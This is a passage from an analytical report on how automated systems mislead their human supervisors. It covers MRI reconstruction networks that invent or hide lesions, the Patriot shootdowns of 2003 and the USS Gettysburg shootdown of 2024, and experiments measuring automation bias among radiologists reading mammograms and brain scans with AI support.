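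A radiologist can't tell from the image alone which details the scanner measured and which the network supplied. In older methods, missing measurements often caused ghosting or blur, which radiologists recognise as faults. Training teaches the network to remove those signs and produce an image that looks like a complete scan. If a lesion is missing from the image, the radiologist sees normal tissue in its place. A diagnostic AI that reads the same image has the same problem, so its agreement with the radiologist would not be independent evidence.

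### From demonstrations to measurements

In an influential 2020 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Vegard Antun, Anders Hansen and colleagues showed that almost undetectable changes to the input could make several networks produce images with severe false structures. They also found that a small structural change, such as a tumour, could fail to appear in the image. The researchers had searched for changes that would cause errors, so they showed that such failures were possible but not that they were common.

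A more recent clinical study tested Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial reconstruction tool, on accelerated brain scans. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) quotes its results. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, but 84.8% of the accelerated sequences had artefacts that the standard ones did not. (A sequence is one type of MRI image, and an examination usually includes several.) In two patients, new bright areas in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, although the images looked slightly better overall than the standard ones. Other sequences from the same examinations showed no lesions there.

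The 84.8% covers all new artefacts, not just invented lesions. Most of the artefacts may have been harmless, and skipping measurements can cause artefacts even without a network. The other sequences were useful because they gave the radiologists a separate set of measurements. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* suggests reconstructing several sequences jointly to reduce hallucinations. That may well improve each image, but details could carry over from one sequence into another, which would make the sequences less useful for checking each other.

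Nobody has a good estimate of how often these tools hide a real lesion, partly because developers mostly rely on standard image-quality scores, which average the error over the whole image. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI and found only 18 that recorded both such a score and readers' assessments of the same data. One of the most common scores, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), rises as the average squared error falls. A developer comparing two networks by PSNR would hardly notice if one erased a 100-cubic-millimetre lesion caused by a small stroke. Mai and colleagues calculate that this would change the PSNR by about 0.03 decibels, equivalent to a 0.7% change in the average squared error.

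Human ratings have problems too. In a 2020 competition using the public fastMRI dataset, agreement among the readers was only 0.457 and 0.386 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Reader assessment was especially rare in studies of generative networks, which can invent plausible tissue. Hallucination was mentioned in 39% of these studies, but only 11.3% included readers. Mai and colleagues also found no named dataset that covered acute stroke or bleeding, so developers lack public raw data for testing whether a network preserves some of the most urgent findings. Their counts are minimums because they come mainly from titles and abstracts.

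### Comparing the image with the scanner's data

One proposed check is to calculate what the scanner would have measured if the image were correct and compare the result with the actual measurements. In the four-pixel example, an image of 5, 5, 8, 5 would give sums of 10 and 13. The scanner measured 10 and 10, so the image must be wrong. But an image of 5, 5, 8, 2 passes the check whether or not the lesion is real.

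Iagaru and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. If an image agrees with the measurements to within the noise, any false detail in it must be almost invisible to the scanner:

‖f(x + d) − f(x)‖ ≤ 2ε

Here x is the true image, d is the false detail, f gives the measurements that an image would produce, and ε is the noise level. The check therefore detects false details that contradict the data, but not those that are consistent with the data. In a test on blurred pictures of handwritten digits, networks trained with added noise turned some digits into convincing false ones, and every image they produced passed the check.

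A better network can't remove this limit; the scanner has to measure more. If two realistic images fit the same measurements, any single reconstruction must differ from at least one of them by at least half the distance between them. A network could output a compromise of 5, 5, 6.5, 3.5, but two of its pixels would be wrong by 1.5 whether or not the patient had the lesion.

Iagaru and colleagues also propose a test for a particular detail, such as a possible cyst. The radiologist selects the area and a replacement for it, for example normal tissue from another scan. Software then makes only the part of the change that the scanner could not have detected, and blends it into the image. If the cyst disappears and the result looks realistic, the radiologist can't tell from the scanner's data whether the cyst is there. If the cyst stays, or the altered image looks unnatural, the data support the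 cyst's presence.

In the four-pixel example, replacing the lesion in 5, 5, 8, 2 with normal tissue leaves both sums unchanged. The software can remove the lesion completely and still match the measurements, so the lesion might not be real. If the image were 5, 5, 8, 8, the same replacement would lower the second sum from 16 to 10. The scanner would have detected that difference, so the software leaves the bright spot in place and the radiologist has good reason to believe it is real.

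This test gives the radiologist evidence about one detail instead of a general warning about the whole image. It needs the raw data, an accurate linear model of the scanner, and someone to choose a realistic replacement. It can show that a lesion might be missing from a normal-looking area, but only if the radiologist thinks to test that area. An automatic alternative searches a collection of scans for different images that fit the same measurements. It rarely found any in the fastMRI collection, but that may only be because the collection was too small.

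Another approach is to generate several images that fit the data and map where they differ. The map can direct attention to doubtful areas, but if all the images contain the same false detail, it will show that detail as certain.

Repeating a doubtful sequence at full length gives new measurements and still preserves most of the time saved by acceleration. If a sequence takes four minutes in full and one minute when accelerated, repeating it in full for one patient in ten brings the average to 1.4 minutes per patient. But a radiologist will ask for a repeat only if something looks doubtful, and an image from which the network has removed a lesion may look normal.

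## Radar: identifying aircraft from symbols on a screen

An air-defence crew usually sees a symbol on a map with a few numbers beside it, whereas a radiologist sees a picture of the patient. The symbol may stand for something tens of kilometres away. If its label is wrong, the crew may shoot down an aircraft from its own side, as US crews did during the invasion of Iraq in 2003 and over the Red Sea in 2024. The published findings on both cases describe conventional automation, not trained models.

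### From echo to track

A radar sends out pulses of radio waves and measures how long each echo takes to return. Because the pulse travels out and back:

distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

An echo that arrives after 0.4 milliseconds comes from 60 kilometres away, and the direction of the beam gives the bearing. An aircraft twice as far away returns only a sixteenth of the power. Software has to pick these faint echoes out of electronic noise and reflections from waves, rain and birds. In the simplest scheme, it divides the sky into small cells and keeps only those where the signal passes a threshold. If noise alone passes the threshold in one cell in a million, a radar that checks a million cells per sweep will produce one false detection per sweep on average. A higher threshold would remove most false detections but also some distant aircraft, and the crew doesn't see anything the software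 discards.

A detection is only a point, so the software next links points from successive sweeps into a track. It predicts where each known object should be by now, looks for a detection nearby, and corrects its estimate:

new position = predicted position + α × (measured position − predicted position)

Suppose an aircraft 60 kilometres away approaches at 250 metres a second and the radar sweeps every four seconds. The software predicts a distance of 59.0 kilometres at the next sweep, but the radar measures 59.2. If α is 0.5, the new estimate is 59.1. The difference in brackets is a residual, like the one for the storage tank. With a larger α, the estimate follows a sharp turn sooner but also follows more of the noise.

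A track can be wrong in ways its symbol doesn't show. When two aircraft pass close together, the software may link each one's detections to the other's track, so their labels swap. If the radar loses an aircraft for a while, its track ends, and the aircraft may reappear as a new track without its label. Interference can also produce false detections that happen to line up, so the crew sees a track where there is no aircraft.

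### From track to label

Software can classify a track by its speed, height and path. A ballistic missile comes down steeply and very fast. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions, flies straight at the radar, and an anti-ship cruise missile flies low towards a ship. Friendly aircraft sometimes fly in similar ways. A jet returning to an airfield behind a radar battery descends towards the battery, and one landing on an aircraft carrier flies low towards ships.

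Crews rely heavily on a radio query called identification friend or foe (IFF) to tell friendly aircraft from threats. The battery or ship sends a coded question, and a friendly aircraft's transponder automatically returns a coded answer. Aircraft also broadcast their identity and position over Link 16, a military data network, and some ships can share radar measurements directly. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three US cruisers with the Aegis combat system, describes these checks in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He writes that an Aegis cruiser sends the IFF query automatically before any missile launch and cannot fire at a target that returns a valid reply.

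A valid reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much harder to interpret. The object may be hostile, its transponder may be broken or set to the wrong code, or the equipment that sends the query may have failed. Missiles never answer the query. In an example with partly invented numbers, a radar observes 4,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy missile, roughly the ratio in Iraq in 2003. The software recognises every missile but also labels one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as a missile, so four friendly aircraft get the label for each real missile.

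| Friendly aircraft that fail to reply | Silent friendly aircraft labelled as missiles, per real missile | Share of silent "missiles" that are friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 4% |
| 10% | 0.4 | 29% |
| 100%, because the query equipment has failed | 4 | 80% |

In the last row, the crew can learn nothing from silence, as with the indicator light at Three Mile Island. A crew unaware of the fault will keep interpreting silence as if the first row applied.

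Very little of this reaches the screen. The crew sees a symbol for friendly, hostile or unknown, along with the track's speed, height and heading. An "unknown" aircraft that received a query and didn't answer can look the same as one that never received a query. The raw data wouldn't help much either, because at long range an aircraft's echo is often just a blip. To exceed the accuracy limit, the crew needs independent evidence, such as a flight plan, another unit's radar or a pilot's voice.

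### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and shorter-range ballistic missiles. Its computer tracks and classifies objects while a small crew supervises from a van. *Patriot Wars* (2017), a personal history of the system by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

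Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and more crowded airspace, where it is much more likely to misidentify an aircraft. In its first guidance, the Army therefore told units not to use the automatic mode. Units used it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came away with great confidence in the system.

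In 2003, Patriot units were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general air-defence role, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. The system classified a British Tornado jet as one of these missiles, no valid identification friend or foe (IFF) reply contradicted the classification, and a battery shot the jet down. According to the Army report *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), the crew had less than ten seconds to decide. Calling another unit could easily have taken longer.

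As a safeguard, commanders then kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look and returned a launcher to ready. Later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it approached the supposed missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and destroyed it.

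Hawley's 2007 report describes the F/A-18 as misclassified, but according to the later account, the crew fired at a radar track that matched no real object. An IFF query sent to empty sky gets no reply, and a crew would expect none from a real missile either. Hawley doubts that the crew knew at the time that they had engaged an F/A-18.

The two shootdowns killed three aircrew. US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counts eight of the nine missile interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success. It also lists an incident in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

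The 18% error rate mostly reflects how rare enemy missiles were, rather than a very inaccurate classifier. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and around 60 Patriot units were in the field. If every unit had observed every flight, there would have been nearly 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. No unit could see everything, so the real number was lower, but the Defense Science Board still puts it in the millions. Two of those chances ended in a shootdown. With so many chances, even a tiny error rate will produce some shootdowns.

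The board could not establish the exact causes from the available data, but it identified three weaknesses. The IFF system then in use, Mode 4, performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Patriot, warships and radar aircraft also shared and matched their tracks poorly, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The Patriot system also ran largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile.

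### Automatic in practice

Hawley puts more weight on the crews' preparation. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but training did not cover the problem. The developers did not fully correct it and assumed that operators would catch the errors, but no test checked whether operators could. Army culture encouraged "trusting the system without question", and the Army's board of inquiry criticised training for emphasising "rote drills". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

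Hawley argues from this history that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. A crew that can't judge the label will let the system fire in automatic mode, and in semi-automatic mode will approve what it recommends, because that is what the crew has practised. The software's classification therefore decides the outcome in both modes. US policy requires "positive human control" of such weapons, but in Hawley's experience this could mean little more than having someone at the console.

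The argument fits the F/A-18 case well, since a tactical director who had practised with launchers on standby and batteries in automatic mode might have given a different order. It is less convincing for the Tornado. An expert might have noticed that the track's speed or height didn't suit a missile, or remembered that the software made this kind of mistake. But training only affects how much of the available evidence a battery crew uses. It can't supply a missing IFF reply or a link to another radar, and without those the crew may not have had enough evidence to identify the Tornado.

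Hawley has also come to doubt that training could be enough. He writes that it is, in many respects, unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. The commanding general at the Army's air-defence centre described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had warned the Army about automation in a 1992 paper, so he had some stake in this explanation. But the Defense Science Board independently recommended giving operators more control and training them on confusing scenarios with surprises.

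### What the Army changed

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took the quickest remedy and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. They fired no more missiles in the campaign. A ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to ask permission, so the rule largely removed the defence against ballistic missiles as well as the danger to friendly aircraft. No more ballistic missiles came, which Hawley calls lucky. The Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot fire in 2017.

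The Army also rewrote much of the software and tried out a new coordination centre, because two people in a van could no longer handle the job. It modelled the centre on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, where a larger team has more information. In a 2006 field test, tracks dropped out or merged wrongly, connections failed, and friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 remained "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. The test crews had fallen behind in their training, so the result doesn't show how well the new design would have worked with capable operators. But Army evaluators concluded that the new version demanded more skill than the existing training standard provided.

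By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong and had added more oversight of decisions to fire. Trainees practised with incidents like those of 2003 and learned to question the system's classifications. But training was not much longer, and crew members still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley does not give error rates, so it is hard to say how much the changes helped.

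### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

USS Gettysburg is an Aegis cruiser, with the kind of combat information centre that the Army had wanted to imitate. In December 2024 it was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking ships with drones and missiles. In the early hours of 22 December, local time, the cruiser fired one missile at each of two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The two crew members of one jet ejected just before the missile struck. The other missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

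In December 2025, the Navy released a heavily redacted report on its investigation. The table combines details from two accounts of it, Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

| Source of evidence | Condition that night |
|---|---|
| IFF | Failed intermittently, sometimes showing old data or no valid replies |
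| Link 16 | Performed poorly for weeks and went down for about three hours that evening |
| The ship's own radar | Covered less of the sky while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the launches |
| Radar aircraft overhead | Had trouble with its radar |
| Flight plans | The air-defence briefing didn't reach every unit, and the ship's crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed |
| Voice radio | Some messages went unacknowledged, and the crew ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire |

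A new watch had also taken over in the combat information centre while the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know the IFF equipment was faulty. The jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. The ship had recently faced real drones and cruise missiles, and its crew mistook the jets for more missiles. Eyer writes that a ship under attack is expected to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". Under such a rule, an IFF fault can make a friendly aircraft a target.

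The investigators nevertheless concluded that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the shootdown, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Some of the clearest evidence came after the first launch, when someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," and the strike group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols where a missile was supposed to be. Yet the officer monitoring the battle for the strike group's commander did not give an order to hold fire until almost five minutes after the first report. The two launches were about a minute apart, so a prompt order might have spared the second jet. The investigators found that the admiral in command should have stopped the second launch.

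Eyer gives more specific examples of lost evidence. In his account, one operator received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landing, but someone identified the jet as a missile when the radar picked it up again. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, but the message got stuck in the ship's computer. Eyer also writes that the same software held up Link 16 identity messages and IFF replies. If so, checks that seemed separate failed from a common cause, much like the seismic stations in Nevada. Eyer relied on unnamed people and wrote ten months before the Navy released its report, and the published findings do not confirm these details.

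### What automation bias leaves out

Investigators blamed over-reliance on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. The crew took the absence of a friendly symbol as meaningful, which resembles the omission errors in Skitka's flight experiment. But Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail, whereas the warning about Gettysburg's equipment never reached the people who needed it.

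Several crew members told investigators that IFF failed often, but that knowledge didn't pass from one watch to the next. Even an operator with no automation bias, who had good reason to think IFF was working, would have treated a missing reply as a sign of danger. The operator's reasoning could be sound and still lead to the wrong answer, because it assumed the conditions in the first row of the earlier table when the ship's actual conditions were much closer to those in the last row.

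The evidence was also scattered among many people. "Sufficient information" describes what the strike group knew as a whole, and the captain may have had only a small part of it. An investigator who collects all of it afterwards can easily overestimate how clear the situation looked at the time. Hawley makes this objection to the Army board's finding that the Patriot tactical director had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. The objection applies less strongly to Gettysburg, where people recognised the mistake at the time but could not stop the firing.

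Poor preparation made it harder for the crew to combine the information they had. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and took no part in planning that day's airstrikes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", which means speaking up insistently when something looks wrong. A crew trained only to be more sceptical of its screens could still have made most of these mistakes.

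A simple improvement would be showing the equipment's condition next to the label, so that "unknown, no reply" looks different from "unknown, IFF unreliable". Each new watch would then get the warning automatically, provided the system could detect its own faults. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, not only cruisers. Since the shootdown, the Navy has started 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis problems, but that spending doesn't show that crews now identify aircraft more accurately. A good test would be to make equipment fail without warning during an exercise, since Patriot crews did worst when something unexpected happened.

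### The losses of 2026

Friendly fire has since destroyed more US aircraft, but the public findings are too limited to explain how. On 2 March 2026, local time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. CENTCOM did not explain the mistake but said an investigation was under way. A press report that a single Kuwaiti fighter shot down all three remained uncorroborated, according to Janes.

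On 4 December 2026, the pilot of a US F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary military assessment reported in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). It was unclear whether anything had hit the jet, and a full investigation was continuing.

### What a trained classifier could add

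Before 2003, Patriot's developers responded to classification errors by adding more artificial intelligence and "non-cooperative target recognition", according to Hawley. The latter identifies an aircraft from its radar echo, without a reply from its transponder. For example, the spinning blades at the front of a jet engine can add a faint pattern to the echo, which a model could learn to recognise. Hawley complained that the hardware and crew together remained unreliable.

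A recognisable engine pattern would be useful evidence when IFF fails, because it doesn't depend on a transponder or a shared code. However, the radar would miss the pattern if there was a gap in coverage or the aircraft flew at an angle that hid the engine. The pattern also identifies only the type of aircraft, not whose side it is on, so it would help to tell an F/A-18 from a cruise missile, but not a US F/A-18 from a Kuwaiti one.

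Proving that such a classifier is safe enough would be difficult. To be 95% confident that it mistakes fewer than one friendly aircraft in a million for a missile, testers would need about 3 million independent observations without an error. Repeated sweeps of an aircraft on the same flight aren't independent, and the 2003 campaign had only 41,000 flights. Testers could add simulated echoes, but these would include only the kinds of interference and equipment failure that the testers had thought of.

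## Medical scans: when the AI's advice is wrong

Unlike a radar crew, a radiologist can usually examine the same image that the AI analysed. A trained reader should therefore be able to catch the algorithm's own mistakes, even though the image isn't independent evidence. In experiments, radiologists have often followed wrong advice anyway, yet AI-supported reading has found more cancers in large screening programmes.

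### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from normal to highly suspicious and guides follow-up. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI but simulated by the researchers, which let them control the mistakes. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

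| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers had more than 15 years' experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Someone who copied every AI suggestion would have rated 28 of the last 40 mammograms correctly, or 70%. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced readers would have rated about 62% correctly and the very experienced about 71%, so even the experts, who could see the images, would have done barely better than someone copying the AI.

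The danger in everyday practice is smaller than in the experiment, because a clinical AI that was wrong on 30% of mammograms would probably not stay in use for long. Every mammogram came with an AI suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how well the same readers would have rated the 12 difficult ones without one. Requiring an exact rating is also a strict test, since the difference between two neighbouring categories may not affect the patient.

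Some of the effect may have little to do with automation. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy whether or not it had that label.

### False alarms on brain scans

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial AI that marks possible aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Nine radiologists read twenty MRI examinations of the brain's arteries with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart. In half of the examinations, the AI wrongly marked at least one spot, such as a harmless loop in a vessel. When the AI was available, the radiologists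 had to look at its marks first.

The three least experienced readers were the most affected. Without the AI, they rated the falsely marked arteries as certainly free of aneurysms in 19 of 30 readings. With it, they did so in 7, and they recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times instead of 9. The moderately experienced readers gave the "certainly free" rating 18 times without the AI and 14 times with it, a difference that could be chance. The very experienced readers gave it 19 times either way.

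The AI also helped. The inexperienced readers found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with the AI. Average reading time across the nine radiologists fell from 179 seconds to 136.

Experience protected readers much better here than in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, although groups of three are too small to be conclusive. The type of advice may explain some of the difference. An expert can recognise that a marked artery is just a normal loop, whereas choosing between two BI-RADS categories is partly a matter of judgement.

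A reader can also recognise a false alarm and still act on it. Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to order a follow-up for legal reasons, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, found that in 19.4% of the cases that trainees classified correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the patient's management to match the estimate.

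AI doesn't always help radiologists work faster or find more aneurysms. Di Noto, Jankowski and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, gave two radiologists 100 scans and let them choose whether to open the original or the AI's version first. The AI alone found 74% of the aneurysms. With the AI, the junior radiologist's sensitivity rose from 78% to 83%, which was not statistically significant, and the senior radiologist's stayed at 87%. Both took longer with the AI. Kim and colleagues' readers may have been faster because they started from the AI's marks and searched the rest of the scan less.

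### Cancers that the AI does not mark

Kim and colleagues chose cases for their false alarms, so their experiment shows little about missed aneurysms. Many of the people reading the scans assumed that the makers had tuned the AI for high sensitivity, and weren't very worried about what it might miss.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) suggests that when an AI misses a cancer, readers can overlook it even if they would have caught it alone. Ten readers from the NHS screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy cases that it wrongly flagged. With the AI, the readers' median sensitivity on the missed cancers fell from 71% to 39%. Their specificity on the false alarms rose from 21% to 39%, so they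 wrongly flagged fewer of these healthy cases than they had alone.

The AI's suspicion scores may explain that improvement. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI put three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on the mammogram without the AI, but only two did with the AI. The low scores next to the marks could well have reassured them.

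Eye-tracking showed that readers paused slightly less often on the missed cancers, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain the whole drop in sensitivity. Some readers may have seen the cancer but dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it, as Alberdi and colleagues suggested about older mammography software.

The readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone once they had the AI, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* found this pattern in 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Radiologists flagged 59% of the mammograms without AI and 46% with it. Their sensitivity fell from 84% to 78%, and their specificity rose from 67% to 85%. In the original screening, where cancer was rare, radiologists had flagged 34% of the same mammograms. Readers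 evidently behave differently in an experiment where they see many more cancers than usual.

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial by the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that even experts used to a good AI might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases.

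### Studies that found less harm

Doctors who agree with a wrong AI may have been wrong without it too. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its mistake in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. The other 12 diagnoses changed from right to wrong, so counting all 93 as automation bias would overstate it.

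Those 12 are a tiny share of all the readings, but at most 39 of the 120 diagnoses can have been right without the AI. Pathologists who had the right answer therefore gave it up at least 31% of the time when the AI contradicted them. Overall harm was low mainly because the AI was accurate and because, when it was wrong, pathologists would often have made a mistake anyway.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, found an automation bias rate of about 7%, though AI improved participants' performance overall. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent but may have made it more severe. Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes* describes a 2025 study of 12 radiologists and 150 women in which AI support made cancer detection more accurate without lengthening reading time. The benefit was modest, since average sensitivity and specificity did not change measurably.

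### Results from screening programmes

MASAI, in Sweden, was the first randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to finish. It assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) write in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* that the radiologists looked at each mammogram first without the AI's marks and then with them.

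Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual method, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the final results included 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a normal screening result and before the next round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

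The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, though this was enough to meet the trial's standard for being no worse. MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer. It also did not measure overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, which may account for some of the extra cancers.

Larger programmes without random assignment also detected more cancers with AI. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, radiologists in a German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, while recalling about the same share of women. After Denmark's programme introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and recalls fell by about a fifth. The groups' radiologists or patients may also have differed, so these figures are weaker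 evidence than MASAI's.

### How both findings can be true

The experiments measure what happens when the AI is wrong, while the programmes measure the average over all women. Suppose the AI raises readers' sensitivity by 10 percentage points (an invented figure) on the cancers it marks and lowers it by 32 points on those it misses, as in Taib and colleagues' test.

| Share of cancers the AI misses | Gain on marked cancers | Loss on missed cancers | Change in overall sensitivity |
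|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0 points | 3.2 points | +5.8 points |
| 35%, as in the test | 6.5 points | 11.2 points | −4.7 points |

The readers behave the same in both rows. With these numbers, AI helps overall as long as it misses fewer than about 24% of cancers. A good average therefore doesn't show that radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. A radiologist might have spotted some of MASAI's 82 interval cancers without AI, but AI may have helped to find a larger number of other cancers.

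The trial also changed both how many radiologists read each mammogram and what they saw, so its results can't isolate the effect of the AI's marks on a reader. The AI's ranking may explain much of the difference in results between the two groups, because it directed a second radiologist to the mammograms most likely to show cancer.

### Reading before seeing the AI's answer

Radiologists are often advised to form an opinion before they see the AI's. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane describes this as the easiest available protection against anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to the first answer one sees. But the measured benefit is small, even in Pesapane's own experiment.

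In that experiment, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that when readers saw the AI's rating first, they followed a wrong one in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they gave their own rating first, they abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%). Adding heatmaps roughly halved both rates. The experiment had only six readers and a very high AI error rate, so it can't show how often this happens in a clinic, but it gives little reason to think that having radiologists rate first is enough to solve the problem.

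*Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the two orders among 19 veterinary radiologists who checked animal X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answer at once, and eight gave a provisional diagnosis first. Those who saw it at once agreed with 71% of the findings that the AI flagged, compared with 65% in the other group. On the findings where radiologists usually agree with each other, accuracy depended on whether the AI was right:

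| | AI's answer shown at once | Provisional diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

If these differences are real, making a provisional diagnosis raises accuracy by four points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by two when the AI is right. It would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, but the AI in the study was right on 94% of all findings. The margins of error are too wide to rely on that threshold, but the calculation shows why a provisional diagnosis can protect against bad advice without improving accuracy overall.

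Committing to a diagnosis first has a drawback, because people are reluctant to revise an answer. The radiologists who did this changed only 70 of 10,560 provisional diagnoses, about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. The extra step did not noticeably increase their time per X-ray.

Trainees may be more willing to revise their judgements. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents rated mammograms alone. Four weeks later, they reconsidered the mammograms with their earlier ratings and the AI's output available, and changed 9.7% of their ratings. At first they recognised 72.0% of the breasts that experts rated as suspicious, and with AI they recognised 82.3%. No group took a second look without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from looking again.

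Collecting a first opinion is probably more useful if somebody else resolves the disagreements, as Berger and colleagues' reanalysis suggests.

### AI as a second reader or a filter

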